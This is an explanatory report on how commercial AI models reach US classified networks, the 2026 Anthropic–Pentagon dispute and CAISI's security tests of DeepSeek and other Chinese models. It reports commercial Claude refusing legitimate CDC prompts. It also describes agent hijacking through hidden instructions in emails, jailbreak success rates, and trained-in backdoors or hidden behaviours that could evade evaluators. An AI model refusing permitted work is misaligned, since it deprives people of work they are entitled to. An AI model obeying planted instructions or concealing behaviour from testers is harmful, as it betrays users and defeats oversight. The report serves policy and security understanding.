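# Commercial AI models on classified government networks, and how officials judge a model to be a national-security risk

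## What it takes to run a commercial model on a classified network

A large language model is a computer program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers questions, summarizes documents, writes code and, when given access to other software, carries out tasks for a user. Since 2024, US intelligence and defence agencies have run commercial models, built by private companies for the general market, on classified networks. These government computer networks are cut off from the public internet and may hold information marked Secret or Top Secret. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, says it was the first leading developer to put a model on them. Its chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense,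 which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements with eight firms to deploy AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) named the firms as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection.

Since 2025 the government has refused some commercial models, restricted others and removed one that was already in wide use. No single office decides whether a commercial model is safe enough for classified work. A model needs a series of approvals, which several bodies give on different grounds. The government designed most of these approvals for contractors and cloud computing, before anyone wanted to run a language model on a classified network.

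### Secret, Top Secret and the separate networks

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm a leak could do. Information is Secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A person needs a clearance at the right level and a work-related reason to see either.

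Each level has its own networks. The Pentagon uses NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through guarded gateways, for everyday unclassified work, and SIPRNet for Secret work. Top Secret material travels on other networks used by the intelligence agencies. The classified networks are separated from the internet, so an attacker there has no route in and an employee cannot send a document out by ordinary email.

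Someone who types a question into a commercial chatbot sends it over the internet to machines that the vendor runs or rents, and the answer comes back the same way. A classified network has no such path, so the model has to be installed where the data is.

### From company clearance to a working model

To handle classified information, a company first needs a facility clearance, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, defines as an administrative determination that the company is eligible for access. Despite its name, the clearance belongs to the organization and only sometimes allows it to keep classified material on its own premises. *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a briefing for universities from AUECO, an association of export control officers, explains that the government must need the organization to have access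 and that a sponsor must put it forward. Until the company is cleared, an engineer who personally holds a Top Secret clearance cannot use it on the company's behalf.

The vetting covers a company's ownership and management, and key managers must obtain personal clearances. Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics*, a law firm's guide for young companies, advises applicants to consider limiting foreign shareholders, to find US citizens for key posts and to examine their foreign customers closely. Some firms set up a subsidiary that does only government work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months and ended in a Top Secret clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon excluded it. The order describes in unusual detail how a model runs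 on Pentagon systems, but most of its technical facts come from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut, and they cover only one vendor's arrangements.

The model next needs a cloud service, the rented computing it will run on. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, checks the security of cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. An accredited outside assessor examines the service against a standard catalogue of security controls, and other agencies can then reuse the result. For years FedRAMP's grades were Low, Moderate and High. On 4 May 2026 FedRAMP (2026) renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the grades with classes A to D. Class B is an updated version of Low. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027. The Pentagon documents cited below predate the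 change and use the old names.

AI services can qualify for a faster FedRAMP review. Among other requirements, a service must have demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The vendor must also guarantee that nothing a model learns from a customer's data will leave that customer's environment without permission.

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, and the Pentagon adds its own requirements even for that. It assigns cloud services an impact level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the damage if someone stole, altered or blocked access to it. The current scale has no level 1 or 3. The definitions below come from the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks.

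| Impact level | What the cloud may hold | Minimum basis for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive data that a law or policy protects | FedRAMP Moderate plus Pentagon controls |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon controls |
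| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon controls and a further set for classified data, with cleared premises and staff |

The biggest jump in requirements is from level 5 to level 6. A level 6 cloud must run on infrastructure dedicated to government and separate from everything else the provider operates, although DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. Users reach it over SIPRNet or another approved private circuit. A provider cannot get level 6 approval without cleared premises, and it cannot get premises cleared without a classified contract, so a newcomer has to win the contract before it can get the approval.

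Announcements about AI often also mention a level 7. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the May agreements cover "Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7" environments. DISA's January 2025 guide defines no such level and leaves clouds above Secret to the intelligence community, so the term is presumably shorthand for Top Secret. The Pentagon has since revised its cloud rules, most recently in December 2025 according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a summary by the compliance vendor Knox Systems.

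A cloud service that passes receives a provisional authorization from DISA. The authorization covers that service but not the provider's other products. Software that runs on another company's approved cloud inherits that cloud's compliance but still needs its own provisional authorization.

The vendor then delivers the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the vendor, so companies guard them closely, and an isolated network needs no connection to the vendor. The weights go either into a government cloud or into the platform of a defence contractor, which builds the model into its own software. The Pentagon used Claude in the second way, through partners' platforms, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

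Each time a new Claude model was due for deployment, the cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving it for operational use. The evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with that of earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, but it answered questions and responded to requests. Testing can be slow even for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI product needed months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for such work.

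The last step is an authorization to operate, in which a named authorizing official accepts in writing the risk of running a given system on a given network. The official belongs to the organization that will use the system, and starts from DISA's provisional authorization, then considers the added risks of the particular use. The official is accountable for judging that the remaining risk is worth taking, and another official may weigh the same evidence differently. DISA warns, for example, that civilian agencies may have accepted risks that the Pentagon should not. An authorization from one military service or defence agency is valid only inside it, unless DISA's own authorizing official signs for the whole department.

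Scrutiny continues after approval. The Pentagon's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) describes monthly monitoring and a yearly reassessment of every cloud service with a provisional authorization. Providers must also give six months' notice of a change of ownership, which triggers a review even if the code has not changed.

### How this differs from a chatbot on the internet

The vendor of an ordinary chatbot handles every exchange, so it can log prompts, screen them for signs of misuse, adjust its filters and replace the model overnight. It loses most of these abilities when the model runs on an isolated network.

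Anthropic cannot see the prompts that Pentagon users type. The customer is responsible for record-keeping, and under the Playbook the office that uses a cloud service must turn on its logging. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. The model cannot receive small updates as conventional software does. To improve it, Anthropic must train a new model, and the customer must replace the old one entirely. How far these limits apply to other vendors depends on the arrangement. A company such as Google or Microsoft, which sells both models and cloud services, may have its own cleared staff operating the machines.

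Monitoring changes the most. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that watch for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in, and a usage policy, which is the part of the contract that lists prohibited uses. The version for national security customers keeps the training, so the model may still refuse a request. The real-time safeguards are reduced to a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, because the company has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. A vendor in this position would find it hard to sabotage a running model, and also hard to notice a fault or a breach of contract. Both limits were central to the disputes of 2026.

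Isolation also delays new versions. Commercial developers replace their leading models every few months, but on a classified network each replacement has to go through testing and approval again. Switching to another company's model takes even longer, because contractors have built the old one into their software and staff are used to it. When the Pentagon ordered Claude off its classified networks within six months, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining users would take much longer than the technical removal. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, put the move at about 90% complete just over six months after the order.

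An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The official could not build agents (models set up to carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the model to an inbox on that platform. The complaint is more about missing connections than weak models, and a classified network restricts connections further.

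### Model, system and vendor

An official who rejects a commercial model for a classified network may be objecting to the model, the system around it or the company that made it. People often conflate these objections in public arguments, although each requires different evidence.

An objection to the model is that it may invent facts, refuse legitimate requests or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Language models can behave in ways their makers did not intend, and the court listed as an undisputed fact that this danger grows when the models act with little human supervision. Evidence about these behaviours comes from tests, so its quality depends on the range of situations the testers thought to try.

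The system is everything that surrounds the weights: the machines, the network, the accounts and the people who can read the logs or replace the model. FedRAMP assessors and DISA inspect these things directly. Whether using a model leaks data can depend on the system it runs in. For example, a phone app might send its users' questions to a server abroad. Running the same model on an isolated government machine stops that leak but doesn't change the model's behaviour.

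Judging the vendor means asking who owns it, who works there, which governments have leverage over it and whether it will keep its commitments. The facility clearance is the formal version of this judgement. This is the part of the assessment where officials can most easily end up relying on trust instead of evidence, because they are judging what a company might do later. A good result in one part of the assessment does not settle the others. A company with a Top Secret clearance can make a model that invents facts, and even if a model passes every test, its maker's next model may still need to be examined before anyone accepts it.

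In US procurement law, a supply chain risk is the risk that someone tampers with a product to spy on, disrupt or disable the system that uses it. The usual example is a foreign intelligence service that plants a flaw in equipment before the buyer unpacks it. Two statutes allow the government to exclude a supplier on this ground. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) gives the power to the secretary of defense for national security systems, and Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies generally. Both laws concern deliberate interference. A model that is merely unreliable, or whose terms of use the Pentagon dislikes, can fail its tests or lose its contract without anyone invoking either law.

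## Claude on classified networks, 2024 to February 2026

Agencies seldom describe in public how they run AI on classified networks, and much of what is known about their use of Claude came out because Anthropic sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history as undisputed facts in its order of 27 August 2026. The technical part rests mainly on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The Pentagon controlled the systems and could have contradicted him from its own knowledge, but the government cited his description of the testing in its brief.

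### From first use to the $200 million agreement

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic says it has supported the military since June of that year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in November 2024 Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a company that makes data analysis software for governments, to supply Claude to these agencies. Palantir built the model into software that its customers used on classified networks.

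In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced the models publicly three months later in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, which said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them and that only people working in classified environments had access. The announcement does not give a classification level. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that the models could operate in Top Secret environments. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the product, though it fits Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance.

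The 18 months of vetting also led to personnel clearances, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency approved the company when the usage limits that the Pentagon later rejected were already in force. The vetters therefore either saw no security problem in those limits or did not consider contract terms part of their job.

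In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at impact levels 4 and 5. These authorizations cover only unclassified data. Agencies had already begun using Claude on classified networks through Anthropic's partners.

The largest contract came in July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic under which the Pentagon could spend up to $200 million. It was an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, which exempts experimental work from many of the usual procurement rules. Anthropic said it would help the Pentagon find promising uses and build working prototypes with models fine-tuned (further trained) on Pentagon data. The two sides would also exchange performance results and study how adversaries might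 use AI.

In August the General Services Administration and Anthropic announced a deal covering all three branches of government. The court order calls the product Claude Gov, but Anthropic had reserved those models for classified environments. The August deal presumably concerned a separate version for civilian offices, since the Department of Veterans Affairs later suspended a product called "Claude for Government".

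That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-uses term, which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. The resulting dispute ended in Anthropic's exclusion in February and March 2026.

### How Claude Gov differed from the commercial model

Commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material. This is a reasonable precaution on the public internet, where a secret document pasted into a chatbot has probably leaked. But intelligence analysts routinely work with such documents, so a model that refuses them is of little use. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often and also changed its other safeguards.

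| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | May refuse classified material | Refuses it less often; better with intelligence and defence documents, relevant languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data |
| Monitoring during use | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes step in | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot step in; Anthropic cannot read the scores |
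| Usage policy | Anthropic's general list of prohibited uses | Fewer prohibitions, but still none of the mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

As of January 2026, the usage policy allowed agencies to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, which is more than the public dispute of 2026 might suggest. The companies whose platforms carried the model had agreed to this policy, so its limits applied to the Pentagon through the Pentagon's contractors. Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to the limits when it began using Claude Gov.

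In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. A model trained to be wary of questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, could easily hinder people whose job is to study them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust the company. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter. The episode is also weak evidence about Claude on classified networks, since it involved the commercial version.

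### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Once Claude was installed, Anthropic could not read the prompts that Pentagon users typed. According to its brief, it also could not operate or consult classifiers or probes on the Pentagon's systems. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, and a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of particular behaviour.

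Changing the weights would have required access to the system. Anthropic says its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to modify a running model or push changes to it from outside. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, warned in a memo of 2 March 2026 that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. According to undisputed evidence before the district court, however, a deployed Claude model is static, so new data at Anthropic cannot reach it. Its knowledge does go out of date, but this happens without anyone tampering with the model.

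Anthropic also could not turn the model off remotely. If it had fallen out with the Pentagon, it could have declined to supply new versions, but the installed copy would have kept working. The Pentagon assumed much the same when it ordered Claude's removal, since it gave itself up to six months to remove the model and kept using it in the meantime.

In the parallel case that Anthropic brought in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, Michael filed a declaration asserting that Anthropic "can continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery and referring to "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give an engineer access to a deployed model, and that the engineer would then work for the Pentagon and under its oversight. "No access" therefore means no access beyond what the Pentagon chooses to grant. An engineer with an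 account could do damage, as any trusted insider could, but the Pentagon can withdraw the account.

By August the government had stopped claiming in California that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Michael had said that the Pentagon was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and government lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

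### What Anthropic could do before delivery

Anthropic concedes in its brief that it could influence how its models behaved in Pentagon use, but "only prior to operational deployment". That influence is still considerable, because a developer chooses what a model learns from, which answers training rewards and which requests the model should decline. With Claude Gov, for example, Anthropic deliberately changed how its model responded to classified material. The same methods could make a model refuse more often, or refuse only on certain subjects.

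By the time of the August ruling, this had become the government's main technical argument. Its lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change how a model behaves before delivering it, so that the model followed Anthropic's own moral and policy views. Anthropic would only have to train the next version with a hidden purpose that the buyer failed to notice, and would not need a backdoor into Pentagon networks.

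Such a change would have to get past several sets of testers. Anthropic says Claude Gov models go through the same safety testing as all its other models. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then ran their own evaluations. The Pentagon decided whether and when to install the new version, and it could keep the old one.

The evaluators compared each new model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. This method is good at catching broad changes, such as a new version refusing to summarize intercepted messages when an earlier one had complied. It is much less certain to catch a behaviour that appears only in circumstances nobody tried, a possibility researchers have tested by deliberately planting hidden behaviours in models. The court's account of the evaluations includes no scores or pass marks, so an outsider cannot judge how thorough they were. Anthropic calls them "rigorous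 and multilayered" and says the government could test any aspect of the model's behaviour. The government offered the court no evidence that its own tests would miss a vulnerability.

The Pentagon's testers were more independent of Anthropic than the cloud providers' were. The court describes the cloud providers as third parties, but Claude Gov runs on infrastructure from Amazon Web Services, which Anthropic's corporate disclosure in the D.C. Circuit lists among the owners of 10% or more of Anthropic's shares. Amazon has commercial reasons to test carefully, since a security failure would damage its government business. Even so, the Pentagon's evaluation deserves more weight, because the Pentagon had no stake in Anthropic and would bear the consequences of a bad model.

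### What agencies used Claude for

More is publicly known about how agencies installed Claude than about how they used it. In its June 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment as uses that customers "may choose". A month later, it reported that defence and intelligence organizations were using Claude inside Palantir's software to process and analyse large amounts of complex data quickly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, but did not say that they would use it on a classified network.

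The evidence that the military used Claude in actual operations is firmer. In an April 2026 order, three D.C. Circuit judges wrote that the Pentagon had begun in 2024 to use Claude "in connection with various military operations" (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 26 February 2026, Anthropic promised to help avoid disruption to "ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions" if the Pentagon dropped Claude. In these statements, neither the judges nor Anthropic named an operation or said what Claude contributed.

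Michael described one case in more detail in his declaration of 17 March 2026. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Michael maintained that the contract clearly allowed the use. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was questioning Claude's ability to do the task, the ethics or legality of the use, or something else. Anthropic took no step to stop the use, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. The incident shows that Claude was used in a real operation through a contractor's software. It also suggests that Anthropic could learn little directly, because it could not see its customer's prompts and had to ask someone who could.

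The public knows how well Claude performed only from officials' praise, which Anthropic reported without measurements. Anthropic's head of policy said that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, and the government did not dispute this account. Anthropic also quotes Pentagon officials who called Claude "far and away the best" model. The Pentagon did, however, build Claude into its operations and expand its use.

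Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where the usage limits had obstructed a military operation. His statement alone is weak evidence that none had occurred, because Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The company would not have seen, for example, an officer giving up on a task because the policy forbade it.

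## DeepSeek and other Chinese models: origin as a ground for refusal

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the company's help. DeepSeek also offered R1 through a chatbot app that soon topped the iPhone App Store's charts. Within weeks, several governments had barred the app from official devices, mainly on the grounds that the company is Chinese and stores its users' data in China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models for security risks, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models months later.

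### The bans of early 2025

Some Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot for several days before the department blocked the website. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025), a briefing from a US non-profit that advises state and local governments, cites a Bloomberg report for this and lists other early bans, also mostly from press reports. The chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives declared the app unauthorized on House devices pending a review, and warned that attackers were already using DeepSeek to deliver malicious software. The Navy and NASA barred it on privacy and security grounds, and several state governors banned it from state devices.

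Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority banned the service nationwide. Taiwan, Australia and South Korea barred only government agencies from using it, citing national security.

### The app and the weights

Under DeepSeek's privacy policy, everything a user types into the app goes to servers in China. The company also collects users' email addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and typing rhythms. The Center for Internet Security argues that Chinese intelligence and data laws allow the state to obtain such data from any company based there. On that view, the Chinese government could obtain a draft contract that an official pastes into the app.

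Researchers soon found more specific problems. The head of Feroot, a security company, said that DeepSeek's web version contained code that could send user data to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company that US regulators have barred from the American market since 2019. Other experts confirmed to the Associated Press that the login system had a link to China Mobile. One of them saw no data being sent in his tests but thought the link was probably active for some users. The Center calls this code a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden route out of a system. The code was part of the website, so people who download the weights never run it. The cloud security company Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database of more than a million records, including chat histories. The database became inaccessible within half an hour of Wiz's warning.

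An agency that installed R1's weights on a classified network would avoid all of these problems, but it would still need to know how the model behaves. The model might give slanted answers, follow an attacker's instructions, or contain a trained-in backdoor. Keeping the app off official phones does not reduce these risks, and most of the early bans did not address them.

### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

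CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the name CAISI in June 2025, and many expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it kept testing models, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study the leading Chinese ones and publish the results. The office has since changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but nearly all the evaluations below appeared under the name CAISI.

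CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by its parent agency, NIST, describes the design. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four US models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The testers used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some private, the latter built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that they ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's own service. The results therefore apply to the weights, not to how the app handles data.

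CAISI later republished the main capability scores. They give the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
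| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

In its summary, NIST said the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. The 20% is a relative figure. The gap is about 12 percentage points in software engineering and more than 33 points on Cybench. The models are nearly level on general knowledge.

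DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best closed American models, but it was a serious competitor for an agency that wanted to hold the weights and run them on its own machines without a vendor. Of the US models in the table, only gpt-oss allows that, and V3.1 beat it on every benchmark except the two cyber ones. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on science and both mathematics tests.

CAISI found that one US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This surprised many people because DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, so a model with a low price per word could still cost more if it needed more words or more attempts. The result depends heavily on the choice of GPT-5-mini for the comparison. Daily Security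 Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI explained this choice and acknowledged the comparison's limits.

The widest gaps were in security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. It also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Finally, it asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and checked the answers for misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's line.

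| What CAISI counted | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that tried to pass on two-factor login codes after a hijacking attempt | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Agents that produced phishing emails after a hijacking attempt | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) |
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| English answers that matched misleading party claims | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
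| Chinese answers that matched misleading party claims | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

On average, agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the US models did.

### What a hijacking rate measures

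CAISI ran the DeepSeek model as an agent in a simulated environment and exposed it to hostile instructions while it worked on a user's task. The agent tried to send login codes to the attacker in 37% of trials, compared with 4% for US models.

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker needs five attempts at a 37% success rate and 57 at 4%. On these figures, the US models are much harder to hijack, but they are not safe against someone who can send a few dozen emails. The comparison is rough because real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones.

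Ratios such as "12 times" need particular care because their denominators are very small. DeepSeek's rate of 37% is about nine times the US rate of 4%. If the US rate had been 2%, the ratio would have doubled to about 18 with no change in DeepSeek's model.

The rate also depends on which attacks the testers try. CAISI had learned this from an American model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It resisted the attacks from earlier tests far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply once the testers developed new attacks for it. A low rate may only mean that nobody has yet looked hard for the model's weak points.

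These results do not measure intent. A model that follows a stranger's hidden instructions will do so whether the stranger works for China, Russia or a criminal gang, and the most likely explanation is that its developer spent less effort training it to resist. The rate also does not account for other defences, such as a rule that a person must approve every message before an agent sends it.

Hijacking is still a risk on a classified network, although isolation reduces the damage. A hijacked agent there cannot send login codes to an outside attacker. But intelligence agencies collect foreign documents and messages, and a foreign government can plant instructions for an AI in them. An agent that follows instructions in an intercepted email could delete files or leave something important out of a summary, even without an outside connection.

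### Where the political slant comes from

Ticong concluded from the local tests that DeepSeek's political slant is in the weights, not in a filter on the company's servers. Other research mostly supports this. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed, and R1 passed none of the ten questions in either English or Chinese. Its written reasoning included the statement that it had to convey China's official position. The researchers also found signs of a server-side filter, as some questions returned an error message instead of an answer. Running a model's weights locally would avoid such a filter but could still produce slanted answers.

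*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and linked it to agreement with the Chinese government. Its test strengthens or weakens this pattern and scores the model's answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang.

Copies of the same open-weight model may not all behave alike. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models and found that R1's answers differed markedly from those of the comparison models, most of them Western. The version of R1 that Amazon Web Services hosts did not show this difference, possibly because Amazon runs it with different settings or additions. An agency would therefore have to test the copy it intends to use.

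An evaluation would also have to test in more than one language. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and about 7% when it asked in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the problem, which matters because analysts who study China often work with Chinese text.

For most government work, a model's slant on Taiwan would be a nuisance. It would be more serious in an assessment of what China might do next, where the analyst may not notice that the model has left out a possibility. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has tested the foreign-policy leanings of several models, including DeepSeek's. Its paper *Hawkish AI?* recommends that national security organizations evaluate their models continuously and have experts fine-tune them, advice that applies whatever country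 a model comes from.

### How the findings changed in 2026

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July 2026. It did not repeat every test each time. Of these three evaluations, only GLM-5.2's covered hijacking and jailbreaking, and it left out political slant.

CAISI still found a gap in capability, putting V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched US models that were only two months old. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its set before seeing the results, and V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model, whose overall ability in June 2026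 matched that of a US model released the previous December and whose cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released in February.

CAISI's finding on cost has reversed since its 2025 report, which is now outdated as evidence that DeepSeek is a false economy. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that met its stated rule, which excluded models that performed much worse or cost much more per unit of text.

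GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, was not easy to subvert, although DeepSeek's results had suggested that Chinese models were as a class. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, chose the best one for each situation, and never succeeded. An automated system that searched for new attacks did find some that worked. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

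GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the US models did. Part of that gap exists because CAISI tested the US models with their vendors' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any, since someone who downloads the weights would have none. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway.

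Other testers' results are also evidence against treating origin as a substitute for testing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against V3.2-Speciale, a closely related model from the same company and country.

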